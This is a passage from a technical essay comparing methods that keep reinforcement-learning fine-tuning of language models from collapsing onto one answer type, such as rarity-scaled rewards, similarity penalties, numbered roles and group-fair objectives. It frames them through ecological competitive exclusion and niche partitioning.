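where p̂ is the outcome's frequency in the group and ε stops the division from producing enormous rewards. An ordinary GRPO update follows. Suppose 15 of 16 responses say coffee, one says tea, and each earns 1. Plain GRPO would give all of them an advantage of zero. After scaling, tea's advantage is about 3.9 and each coffee response's is about −0.26.

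Fitness sharing works under ordinary gradient steps as well as in the replicator equation. Without the limit ε, the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

$$(r_i - r_j) - (p_i - p_j)\,R$$

When tea is very rare and coffee has the rest of the probability, this equals twice tea's reward, so tea recovers whenever its reward is positive. The limit ε weakens this guarantee because, in the replicator equation, it caps a rare type's adjusted reward at r_i/ε. The type can then invade only if its reward exceeds ε times the dominant type's reward. At ε = 0.2, a response with a tenth of the dominant response's reward cannot invade, which may be what a developer wants.

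The strongest results come from HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, such as finding every causal graph consistent with some observations. All the valid answers are known, so Sinha and colleagues could measure what fraction of them a trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
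| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In drug design, the method found 7,371 distinct molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80, compared with 5,695 for the REINVENT algorithm. At a threshold of 0.85 it found 1,580, compared with 418.

How well the method works depends on its settings in ways the theory doesn't explain. With ε = 0.2, recovery on the causal task was 42% for groups of eight, 44% for 16, 26% for 32 and 42% for 64. Sinha and colleagues describe a trade-off between noisy frequency estimates in small groups and unstable weights in large ones, but that would not by itself produce a dip at 32.

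Rewards fitted to human preferences raise another difficulty, though this is an inference, since none of the experiments used such rewards. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the difference between two rewards, but the effect of inverse probability scaling depends on their ratio. If coffee's reward is 0.41 higher than tea's, the rewards could be 0.41 and 0, and tea would disappear, or they could be 10.41 and 10, and the policy would recommend each drink about half the time. If both rewards are negative, dividing by a small frequency makes the rare answer's reward more negative, which puts rare answers at a disadvantage.

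Using e^r as the reward would remove the ambiguity, because adding a constant to every r would multiply all the rewards by the same factor and leave the final shares unchanged. In the drinks example, the rewards would be in the ratio 1.5 to 1, so the policy would settle at 60% coffee and 40% tea. This is the preference-matching policy of Xiao and colleagues, and it would probably share the weakness of their first version, which gave too much probability to meaningless text.

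### A bonus that reverses winner-take-all

G2RPO keeps GRPO's reward and adds a bonus to the advantage. If a problem has n types of correct solution, and type j makes up a share s_j of the correct answers, Rad and colleagues give each of its responses the bonus

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{n\,s_j} - 1\right)$$

The bonus is positive for types with less than an equal share of the correct answers and negative for types with more, and it averages to zero over all correct answers. If 60% of the correct answers use algebra, 40% use drawings and λ = 1.5, each correct algebra answer loses 0.25 and each correct drawing gains 0.375.

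Under GRPO's winner-take-all flow, algebra's share would grow at 0.048 times the rate factor k. The bonus multiplies every such rate by 1 − g. With a perfect checker, g depends on the probability w of a wrong answer:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = (1-g)\,k\,s_i\Big(s_i - \sum_j s_j^2\Big), \qquad g = \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}}$$

The bonus changes a rare type's invasion growth rate from −k to (g − 1)k. When g is below 1, the leading type still takes over, but more slowly. At g = 1, the systematic force disappears and only drift remains. Above 1, the flow reverses and the even mixture becomes stable. If λ stays at 1.5, g exceeds 1 only when the model gets the problem wrong less than about 69% of the time, so on harder problems the bonus only slows exclusion. Rad and colleagues therefore provide a schedule that varies λ with w to keep g constant.

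They also prove that the formula is essentially unique when there are three or more types. If a bonus depends only on a type's own share, follows the same rule for every type, and changes only the strength of the winner-take-all flow, it must equal a constant divided by the share, plus another constant.

The bonus has a cost in accuracy. It moves updates away from the most common correct type, which is the type whose growth displaces wrong answers fastest. Wrong answers then disappear more slowly than under plain GRPO. To offset this, Rad and colleagues give every wrong answer the same additional adjustment:

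$$\lambda\,\frac{1/n - S}{w\,(S + Z)}$$

S is the sum of squared shares among correct answers, and Z is the same sum among wrong answers. The adjustment is negative whenever the correct answers have unequal shares. In the experiments, it restored the decline in wrong answers to nearly that of plain GRPO.

This neutrality correction partly undoes the bonus. By the paper's formula for uniform adjustments, an extra penalty on wrong answers strengthens the winner-take-all flow among correct ones. Combining the two effects multiplies g by (Z + 1/n)/(S + Z). Suppose there are two methods and algebra has nearly all the correct answers. If the wrong answers are all of one type, a g of 1.5 falls to about 1.13, which still lets the drawing recover. If they are scattered over many types, it falls to about 0.75, and the drawing declines again unless the gain is larger. (These figures are calculated from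 the equations and are not in the paper.)

The main experiments, from which the earlier GRPO results come, used a gain of 1.5 with the correction switched on.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | G2RPO | Qwen3-14B-Base, GRPO | G2RPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct correct clusters | 1.97 | 6.40 | 1.45 | 10.25 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 60.4% | 61.8% | 45.9% | 53.8% |
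| AIME 2025 accuracy | 46.7% | 48.9% | 37.5% | 40.3% |

First-attempt accuracy rose by 1.4 to 7.9 points over GRPO, so rewarding variety did not reduce correctness. The number of clusters is harder to believe. Among 16 sampled responses, the larger model had 3.36 distinct correct clusters before training and 10.25 afterwards, but few competition problems have ten different solutions. The same embedding-based clustering decided which responses earned the bonus and later measured the result, so a model could score well by varying its wording or layout. The larger model's token entropy rose from 0.87 before training to 1.90 afterwards, which is consistent with more varied wording.

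### Weighting advantages by cluster size

A method that sorts responses by strategy avoids some of this problem. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has many solutions on paper that all use the quadratic formula and differ only in how many steps they write out, whereas factoring it into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different approach. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, ask a larger language model to sort the responses to each problem by high-level strategy and to ignore smaller differences. They then multiply each GRPO advantage by a weight:

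$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\,\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where f_i is the number of responses in the same cluster and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is ordinary GRPO. At α = 1, a correct answer whose strategy appears four times gets a quarter of the advantage of a correct answer that is alone in its cluster.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 8,500 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each, and measured the average of pass@k as k runs from 1 to 64, which they call AUC@64. On AIME problems, the model scored 0.131 before training. Ordinary GRPO lowered this to 0.116, while training with uniqueness weights instead raised it to 0.160. The gains over GRPO were smaller for separate models trained and tested on physics (0.228 to 0.236) and medicine (0.560 to 0.564).

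For a more direct test of variety, the researchers compiled the methods people had used to solve 20 hard AIME problems, typically from three to five written solutions per problem. They then checked which of these methods appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem it found all five methods, while the original found two. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, and part of the gain may come from higher accuracy.

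Whether the weight stabilizes a rare strategy or only delays its exclusion is a separate question, which Hu and colleagues don't analyse. The following derivation makes these assumptions:

- Groups are large enough for cluster sizes to match the policy's shares.
- The judge puts correct and incorrect uses of a strategy in the same cluster.
- Every strategy is equally likely to lead to a correct answer.
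- Training takes ordinary gradient steps, and the correct and incorrect uses of each strategy have their own logits.

A strategy with share p_i then contributes a number of correct answers proportional to p_i, each with a weight proportional to 1/p_i^α. Its total push is proportional to p_i^(1−α). The weighted rewards and penalties cancel within each strategy, so no other term affects the comparison. If c_i is the probability of a correct answer that uses strategy i,

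$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{c_i}{c_j} = k\left(p_i^{\,1-\alpha} - p_j^{\,1-\alpha}\right)$$

with k positive and the same for all strategies. The table gives the rate at which algebra pulls ahead of a drawing, in units of k.

| α | Algebra 60%, drawing 40% | Algebra 99%, drawing 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For any α below 1, the more common strategy still pulls ahead. The weight slows exclusion, but it helps least when the strategy is rare, because p_i^(1−α) approaches zero along with p_i. At α = 1 the invasion growth rate is zero and the shares can only drift. (The factor k also shrinks as α rises, but that slows all learning equally.)

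Under the natural gradient, the push becomes proportional to p_i^(−α), so the rarer strategy gains for any α above 0. But ordinary gradient steps describe GRPO better, so the weight is more likely to delay exclusion than to prevent it. Even α = 1 can favour the common strategy if the wrong answers form many small clusters, because each wrong answer then keeps most of its penalty, and penalties raise the probability of whatever is already common.

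Inverse probability scaling and this weight both divide by frequency, but only the former stabilizes, because the two methods divide and subtract the mean in opposite orders. Sinha and colleagues divide the rewards first, which raises the group's mean, and then subtract that mean from each response's reward. A common type therefore loses more in total than a rare one. Hu and colleagues subtract the mean before dividing, so no later step penalizes a strategy for being common.

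The measured gains are consistent with this derivation, because slower exclusion is enough to raise pass@k over a training run of limited length. Tracking the shares of particular strategies over a longer run could show whether they stabilize.

### Penalizing similarity

Sorting responses into clusters forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two solutions are the same. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar instead use a kernel, a function k(i, j) that measures how similar two responses are. They subtract from the objective the average similarity of two random responses, multiplied by a coefficient c, and add an entropy bonus with coefficient ε. Leaving out the KL penalty and constants, a response's fitness is

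$$F_i = U_i - 2c\sum_j k(i,j)\,p_j - \varepsilon \log p_i$$

where U_i is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The sum measures how crowded the response's neighbourhood is. If each type resembles only itself, the second term becomes a constant times p_i, the simple penalty on common types used earlier to illustrate the invasion test.

Suppose algebra is the dominant response and the drawing is rare, both are correct, and their similarity is m on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the drawing's invasion growth rate is 2c(1 − m). The penalty helps a rare response only to the extent that it differs from the common one, so another wording of the algebra gains almost nothing. Both ways of measuring a step lead to the same final mixture, because the penalty is part of a single objective with one best policy.

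A similarity penalty could also encourage a model to find new ways of being wrong. To prevent this, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply the kernel only to pairs of correct responses. Wrong answers then gain nothing from being different, but correct answers still pay for resembling each other, and the payment can cancel their advantage. At the optimum, the ratio of a wrong response's probability to a correct one's is

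$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{correct}}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1 - 2c\,\kappa}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where κ is the correct response's average similarity to the policy's correct responses, with wrong ones counting as zero. Suppressing wrong answers requires 2cκ to be less than 1, so that the penalty for similarity stays below the reward for being correct.

At ε = 0.1, with a penalty of 0.4, each wrong response is about 400 times less probable than a correct one. With a penalty of 0.9, it is less than three times less probable, and with a penalty above 1, it is more probable. Even a penalty of 0.4 may not be safe, because a problem usually has far more than 400 wrong answers, and together they could be more probable than a correct one. The entropy bonus also has to be small.

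The method needs to compare every pair of responses in a batch, which is feasible at the batch sizes used in training. Its main weakness is that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested it only in their 12-solution simulation, where they knew in advance which strategy each solution used. A real kernel would have to learn to identify strategies from text.

### Rarity in the choice of preference pairs

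Rarity can also enter preference training through the data. DPO usually learns from the best- and worst-scoring responses in a sample. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO loss unchanged and choose the pairs differently:

1. Sample many responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses near the top of the range of scores in one pool and those near the bottom in another. A setting ρ determines how wide each pool is.
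3. From the top pool, take the rarest response as the preferred one.
4. From the bottom pool, take the most common response as the rejected one.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 30%, so the pool of responses that can be preferred contains those scoring above 0.7. Coffee scores 1, tea 0.8 and rambling 0.1. While tea is rarer than coffee, tea is the preferred response and rambling the rejected one. If tea becomes more common than coffee, coffee is preferred instead. The choice therefore favours whichever good answer is currently rarer, provided that training keeps drawing new samples. The pool also has a separate, equalizing effect, because differences in score within it don't affect which response is preferred. If tea scored 0.6, it would fall outside the pool and could not be preferred, however rare it was.

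In their first experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They generated 10,000 people with each model and counted the distinct names, cities and occupations, each as a percentage of the valid answers. These percentages averaged 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO with fresh samples throughout training, and 54% after the diverse version. The training reward depended only on whether the answer was in the right format, so this result doesn't involve human preferences.

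In the second experiment, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title, and ArmoRM, a reward model, scored the lists. With ρ at 30%, the diverse version used 75% more distinct words than DPO, and its average score was 6% lower. It used more distinct words than the original model and scored higher. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model used 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The diverse version's lists used 58 different words and had the same average score.

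When the original Llama wrote full stories from these lists, the advantage was smaller. Stories based on the diverse lists had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's lists and scored about 2% lower. With ρ at 50%, they had 30% more distinct words and scored about 7% lower. The number of distinct words is also a weak measure of how much the plots vary.

### Rarity without a reliable judge

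All these methods need a way to distinguish good rare responses from bad ones. A program can do this for arithmetic problems. A reward model does it less reliably, and its mistakes may be worst on unusual text, which is scarce in its training data. Dividing reward by frequency magnifies these mistakes. Suppose coffee gets a reward of 1, tea gets 0.8, and a thousand kinds of nonsense each get 0.01 by error. Under fitness sharing, the nonsense would eventually have about 85% of the probability, because its rewards add up to 10, compared with 1.8 for coffee and tea together.

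Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, deal with an even harder case, in which a model trains on mathematics problems with no answer key. An earlier method, TTRL, rewards whichever final answer is most common among the model's own samples. Zhou and colleagues found that this often improved first attempts but reduced pass@16. Their method, EVOL-RL, adds a reward for novelty but keeps it within fixed bands:

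| Response | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Gives the majority's answer | 0.5 to 1, higher for more novel reasoning |
| Gives another answer | −1 to −0.5, higher for more novel reasoning |
| Gives no valid answer | −1 |

A response has low novelty when its embedding is close to those of other responses. Because the reward ranges for majority and minority answers don't overlap, an unusual argument for a minority answer can never receive a higher reward than a routine argument for the majority answer. The method also includes an entropy bonus and a looser limit on how far an update can raise a response's probability.

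When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on AIME 2024 problems, its pass@16 on AIME 2025 problems was 18.5% with TTRL and 42.0% with EVOL-RL. The novelty reward accounts for only part of the difference, since removing it from EVOL-RL lowered pass@16 to 37.4%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 27.8%. The novelty reward mattered more when the model trained on a different set of 500 problems, where removing it lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%.

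Zhou and colleagues also looked at problems where the majority's answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training, the share of these problems with at least one correct minority answer fell from 45% to 38% under TTRL but rose from 45% to 56% under EVOL-RL. This is evidence that correct minority answers can survive even though they always receive a lower reward than the majority's. Another language model judged that 22% of pairs of correct solutions used different approaches after training, up from 11% before, but it compared only 51 pairs after training and 25 before.

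For a simplified objective in which correctness is known, they prove that a small enough reward for dissimilarity keeps all the probability on correct answers and some of it on every correct method. Their limit on the reward is one divided by twice the largest possible dissimilarity, or 1/2 if dissimilarity is measured from 0 to 1. The condition 2cκ < 1 gives the same limit when correct responses are as similar as possible.

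The bands protect against answers that are unusual and bad, but they would be harmful for questions of taste. If coffee is the majority's answer, every response recommending coffee earns at least 0.5 and every response recommending tea earns at most −0.5. EVOL-RL would then preserve different arguments for coffee while training the model not to recommend tea. A method can't be both cautious about unfamiliar answers and protective of unpopular ones without some other evidence of which unpopular answers are good.

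### When a rare type fails to appear

A reward for rarity also has no effect on a type that the model doesn't sample. Tea at a share of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. If coffee and tea earn equal rewards, inverse probability scaling at that share raises tea's logit at about 13% of the rate in the idealized equation (ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation). At a share of 0.1%, the figure is 1.4%. In practice, the effect therefore weakens as a type becomes rarer, when it should strengthen. Rarity rewards work best if developers apply them from the start, before minority types become scarce.

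### Evidence from human preferences

Most tests of these methods use mathematics or other tasks with checkable answers, where every correct response earns the same reward. Even a modest advantage for rarity can then protect a type of correct response, because the advantage doesn't have to offset a difference in reward. It must be larger when people like some answers more than others.

The story experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to testing this, but all their quality scores came from a reward model. Hu and colleagues describe another method, DARLING, which combines scores for quality and variety. It improved both quality and variety in instruction following and creative writing. These results make it plausible that rewarding rarity can increase variety when a model is also trained on rewards learned from preferences.

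None of the experiments measures whether an answer that a minority of people prefers keeps some of the model's probability. A test could use prompts on which surveys have found a stable split in preferences, such as 60 to 40. Researchers would train one model with a rarity reward and another without it, then compare how often each gives the minority's answer. They would also need to ask people who hold the minority view to rate those answers, because a model might still recommend tea but suggest kinds that no tea drinker would want.

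## Giving each behaviour its own niche

Rarity rewards favour any response type that is scarce. In nature, scarcity usually helps a species for a more specific reason. If different things limit different species, a scarce species finds plenty of whatever it depends on. Ecologists call this niche partitioning, as in the finches that eat seeds of different sizes. A response type would have the same protection if it were limited by something that didn't limit its competitors. In training, that could be the context in which the model answers, the satisfaction of a separate group of people, or a place in a population of specialised models.

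### How many species a habitat can hold

By Levin's rule, the number of species that coexist stably can't exceed the number of limiting factors. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) gives the simplest derivation. When two consumers share one food, each one's growth rate depends on the amount of food, R. At a steady state, each one's growth rate must equal its death rate, so f₁(R) = D₁ and f₂(R) = D₂. These are two equations with one unknown, so both can hold only by coincidence.

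Hening and Nguyen (2018), in *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments*, state the result for any number of species and resources. Species i has abundance x_i and grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{x_i}\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\alpha_i + \sum_j b_{ij} R_j$$

where α_i is its death rate without food, R_j the remaining amount of resource j and b_ij how efficiently the species uses it. If there are more species than resources, at least one species dies out.

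Three invented finches show why. L and S are the remaining amounts of large and small seeds.

| Finch | Growth per bird |
| --- | --- |
| Large-billed | 2L + S − 3 |
| Small-billed | L + 2S − 3 |
| Generalist | 1.5L + 1.5S − 2.9 |

Suppose there are 2.5 units of each seed before any finch eats, and each finch removes seeds in proportion to how well it uses them. Large-billed finches on their own reduce large seeds to 0.7 but small seeds only to 1.6. Small-billed finches then have an invasion growth rate of 0.7 + 2 × 1.6 − 3 = 0.9. Large-billed finches have the same growth rate when they invade small-billed finches, so the two species coexist.

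We now introduce the generalist. If we add the two specialists' growth rates and subtract twice the generalist's, the seed terms cancel and leave −3 − 3 + 5.8 = −0.2. So however many seeds remain, the product of the specialists' population sizes shrinks relative to the square of the generalist's. The generalist can't multiply forever, so at least one specialist must disappear. With these numbers, both do. If the generalist needed 3.1 units instead of 2.9, it would disappear instead. The same kind of cancellation explained why the log-ratio of two response types changes at a constant rate under plain expected reward.

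The theorem assumes that individuals of a species are alike, that species affect each other only through resources, and that the resources eventually run out. It also assumes that growth is linear in the resources, the habitat is uniform, and conditions don't change over time. When these assumptions fail, more species may coexist. For example, two predators can share one prey if one eats the larvae and the other the adults. Random switching between two environments can let two species coexist on one resource, even if the same species would win in both. In simulations with a fluctuating supply of seven resources, *Biodiversity is enhanced by sequential resource utilization and environmental fluctuations* found an average of 28 surviving species.

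Clark and colleagues note that predators, and differences between places or times, can be limiting factors just as food can, if they affect growth independently. But a factor must become scarcer or more harmful as the species it limits spreads. In training, a fixed bonus for tea would not qualify, because it would stay the same however common tea became.

### Separate prompts as separate habitats

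The probabilities of a model's responses sum to one separately for each prompt. "Suggest a drink for the morning" and "Suggest a drink for the afternoon" are therefore like two meadows, each with its own limited space. If people prefer coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, training can preserve both drinks. Even if tea had almost vanished from the model's answers, it would still have a positive growth rate for the afternoon prompt.

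However, this protection doesn't extend to competition within a context. In the morning, tea's invasion growth rate is still its reward minus coffee's, which is negative. Plain expected reward preserves one drink per context, so a model can give many different answers across contexts and still always give the same answer to any one request. Suppose 5% of requests mention the afternoon, and tea has the higher reward only in those. Then 5% of the model's answers would be tea, but a person who never mentions the afternoon would never receive it.

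The contexts must also differ in what they reward. If half the prompts carry the label "role 1" and half "role 2", and people prefer coffee either way, coffee wins under both labels.

### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses labels of exactly this arbitrary kind but adds a reward that makes them diverge. The method, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), trains one model to answer under six numbered roles. The role is a single line in the instructions, such as "You are role 1", with no description of a personality. Training works as follows:

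1. Before training, sample five answers to each prompt from the original model and score them with a reward model. These scores set a quality threshold for the prompt.
2. During training, generate one answer under each of the six roles.
3. Reward every answer for quality. If it passes the threshold, also reward its distance from the most similar of the other five answers, measured with sentence embeddings.
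4. Penalize excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role, then make an ordinary GRPO update.

The training set had 10,000 prompts, of which four-fifths were ordinary instructions and the rest were open-ended questions. The table shows the embedding spread of Qwen3-8B's answers with reasoning mode off. DivPO is diverse preference optimization, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues.

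| Test set | Original model | DivPO | MoDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended questions | 0.132 | 0.274 | 0.482 |
| Prompts designed to test novelty | 0.224 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 0.144 | 0.198 | 0.547 |
| Proposals for future papers | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.176 |

The model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which it took without a role, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. With reasoning on, the spread on open-ended questions reached 0.909, about the same as Jiang and colleagues found between randomly paired responses, so the answers may no longer fit the prompt. The quality figure reported beside it is benchmark accuracy, which doesn't measure whether they do. The novelty prompts had a separate quality score, which fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

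A simplified calculation, which is an inference and isn't in the paper, shows what the roles contribute. Suppose coffee's quality reward is 0.41 higher than tea's, both pass the threshold, and an answer earns a bonus of 1 if no other role gives the same drink. When all six roles answer coffee, none earns the bonus. A role that switches to tea loses 0.41 and gains 1. If a second role also switched, both would lose the bonus. Training therefore settles with one role always answering tea and the other five always answering coffee, so the six answers include both drinks although each role gives only one.

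The bonus would preserve tea even without roles, because it makes each drink limit itself. If the model drew six answers from a single distribution in which tea's share is p, a tea answer would earn the bonus with probability (1 − p)⁵. Tea could still invade, and it would settle at about 16%. A set of six answers would then include tea about two-thirds of the time. With roles, every set includes tea, because the model can divide the drinks up reliably.

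The paper's comparisons are consistent with this. They used shorter training runs, which probably explains why MoDA's spread on open-ended questions is only 0.257 in them, compared with 0.132 for the original model. A version trained with the same role on every answer reached 0.239, about 85% of MoDA's gain. Roles without the diversity reward gave no gain, with a spread of 0.131. The quality threshold was needed to keep answers accurate. A version rewarded only for diversity reached a spread of 0.993, but its benchmark accuracy under the roles fell to 10.7%.

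In practice, a role doesn't always collapse to a single answer. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original model named 18. Since the trained model had six roles, at least one of them must have named seven or more shades. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles chose six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night", and some of those books are unlikely to top many lists.

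### Labels that the model writes itself

MoDA needs someone to supply the role, whereas in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), the model generates its own context. Before each passage of the pretraining text, the researchers inserted short tags describing its content, such as a topic, a location or the people involved, and the model learned to predict both the tags and the text. During supervised fine-tuning, each training response also came with tags, but the researchers excluded the tags from the loss. The model therefore learned to write a good response for given tags without being directly trained on which tags to generate.

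If z stands for the tags, the procedure aims for the distribution

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where R is the pretrained model's distribution over tags and Q is the fine-tuned way of responding to them. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags such as "LOCATION:Baghdad" and then a story to match.

Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. A language model labelled eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels. For the largest model, the results were:

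| Version | Entropy of story features |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model before fine-tuning | 8.56 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 8.30 |
| The same model, answering without tags | 7.01 |

Tags closed about 85% of the gap that standard fine-tuning had opened. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without. But the last row shows that almost all of the variety comes from the choice of tags. Without them, the model's stories are nearly as uniform as those of a model with standard fine-tuning.

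The tags keep competitors apart without making any of them limit itself. The loss excludes the tags, so training doesn't select among them directly and "Baghdad" doesn't compete with more popular settings. If "Baghdad" became rare anyway, for example because fine-tuning changed parameters that the tags also depend on, nothing in the objective would restore it. Its invasion growth rate is zero apart from such side effects.

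All of these results come from imitation, not from preference optimization. If RLHF then rewarded the tags along with the story, the model would come to generate mostly the tags that lead to the highest-scoring stories. Developers could prevent this by excluding the tags from the reinforcement-learning update too, but Springer and colleagues didn't test that.

### Separate rewards for groups of people

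The preferences of different groups could also act as separate resources, but not if training adds the groups' rewards with fixed weights.

Let r_i^g be the value of response type i to group g, and let U_g be the group's satisfaction, the average of these values over the policy's answers. With weights w_g, the sum is

$$\sum_g w_g U_g = \sum_i p_i \Big(\sum_g w_g\, r_i^g\Big)$$

The bracketed term is one fixed number per response type, so average reward is again the only limiting factor. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work that identifies conditions under which the best single policy maximizes this kind of average. The paper calls this approach utilitarian and contrasts it with protecting minorities from harm.

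Now suppose that each group's contribution saturates, so that extra satisfaction counts for less the more a group already has. Using the logarithm of U_g, with weights that sum to one, gives each type the growth rate

$$-1 + \sum_g r_i^g\, \frac{w_g}{U_g}$$

This has the same form as the finch equation. A group's unmet demand, w_g/U_g, takes the place of seeds and shrinks as the policy serves the group better. Each group is now a separate limiting factor, so two groups can sustain two response types. The comparison with the finches is an inference, but the objective is an established one called Nash welfare. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that Zhong and colleagues tried it in 2024, along with the utilitarian sum and an egalitarian objective that maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off group.

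The table compares the three, assuming that each group values its own drink at 1 and the other at 0, with no KL penalty.

| Objective | Tea's growth rate at a 1% share, with 40% tea drinkers | Tea's final share, 40% tea drinkers | Tea's final share, 5% tea drinkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | −0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of logarithms | 39 | 40% | 5% |
| Worst-off group | 1 | 50% | 50% |

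The last two objectives both keep tea among the answers, but the egalitarian one would give half the answers to a group of any size, including one whose preferences came from careless labelling.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the egalitarian objective to language models. Its method works without knowing in advance which group each labeler belongs to. It assigns each labeler to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the reward models and repeats. At each reinforcement learning step, it then finds the worst-off group and updates the policy for that group alone.

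In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. With a single reward model and ten majority users for each minority user, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's 55.1% of the time by the majority's taste and 45.1% by the minority's. MaxMin scored 57.5% and 60.0%. But its users appear to have been evenly split, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model fitted to an even split, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%.

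One kind of answer can satisfy two groups. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, 80% of the simulated labelers wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a model trained with MaxMin learned to write short positive reviews. These reviews are like the generalist finch in the earlier example. Similarly, if coffee drinkers and tea drinkers both value water at 0.7, water displaces coffee and tea under both the logarithmic and egalitarian objectives. That may be a good outcome, but neither group gets its favourite drink.

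Another limitation is that MaxMin averages each group's satisfaction over all prompts. A policy could satisfy coffee drinkers whenever someone asks for a drink and tea drinkers whenever someone asks for a meal. With two groups and no KL penalty, an optimal policy generally needs to mix answers on at most one prompt, however many prompts there are. The groups' rewards then sustain variety across prompts, but the answers to most individual prompts still collapse to one. Applying the saturating objective to each prompt separately would avoid this.

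Comparing groups also requires a common scale, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack because the model uses only the differences between them. Adding 2 to every reward in the coffee drinkers' model wouldn't change the preferences it predicts, but it could make the tea drinkers look permanently worse off.

A reward model fitted to a small group's few comparisons is unreliable. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin served a minority poorly unless the minority made up about 20% of the data. Their method learns features of good responses from everyone's comparisons, then learns how each group weights those features. On film reviews with a 1% minority, it raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a policy trained on the true rewards. On mathematics explanations, it helped minorities of up to 10% but did worse than MaxMin at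 15% and 20%, perhaps because forcing groups to share features reduces accuracy once each group has enough data.

Other successors change how the groups' rewards affect the policy. *APPA* (2026) argues that MaxMin discards the other groups' contributions at each step, and gives each group a weight that adapts during training. These weights create separate limiting factors if each one rises when its group falls behind, but not if they settle at fixed values. *MPO* (2025) identifies unstable training and the resources needed for several reward models as practical obstacles. The experiments with MaxMin and SharedRep-RLHF measured how well the policy satisfied each group, not how many kinds of answer it gave.

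### Populations of specialists

Developers could train several models and let them specialize, instead of keeping every behaviour in one model. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) tested whether competition alone makes learners specialize. The learners were small forecasting programs, not language models. Eight of them competed in each of six domains, including weather, commodity prices and New York taxi traffic. Each domain had five forecasting methods and four to six regimes, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather.

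In each of 500 rounds, the environment entered one regime and every learner chose a method. Only the learner with the best result updated its beliefs about the method it had chosen, and it also raised its recorded affinity for the regime. In some runs, learners received a bonus in the regime for which they had the highest affinity.

Li measured specialization as one minus the ratio of the entropy of a learner's affinities to the maximum possible entropy. A learner with equal affinity for every regime scores 0, and one with affinity for only a single regime scores 1. The average was 0.33 without the bonus and 0.75 with it, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. The specialized populations forecast 26.5% better on average than populations in which every learner used the single best method.

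Wins in each regime act as a limiting factor. If seven learners compete for the clear days and none handles storms well, a learner that masters storms wins every stormy day. A second storm specialist would have to share those wins. Specialists therefore limit their own kind more than they limit others, as stabilization requires.

Several features of the design make the result hard to transfer to language models. Li defined the regimes by hand, and with only one regime the learners have nothing to divide. The number of learners was fixed, so a losing learner stayed in the population, whereas a losing response type disappears from a policy. The index measures how narrow each learner is, not whether the learners differ, so eight storm specialists would score perfectly. Without the bonus, specializing had no direct advantage, because each learner kept separate beliefs about every regime and could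 improve in one without getting worse in another. That may be why the bonus more than doubled the index.

In preference training, using a population of models would move the competition to the choice of which model answers each request. One model might specialize in coffee and another in tea, but a router that learned to maximize average reward would still send every request that just asks for a drink to the coffee model.

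### Who chooses the context

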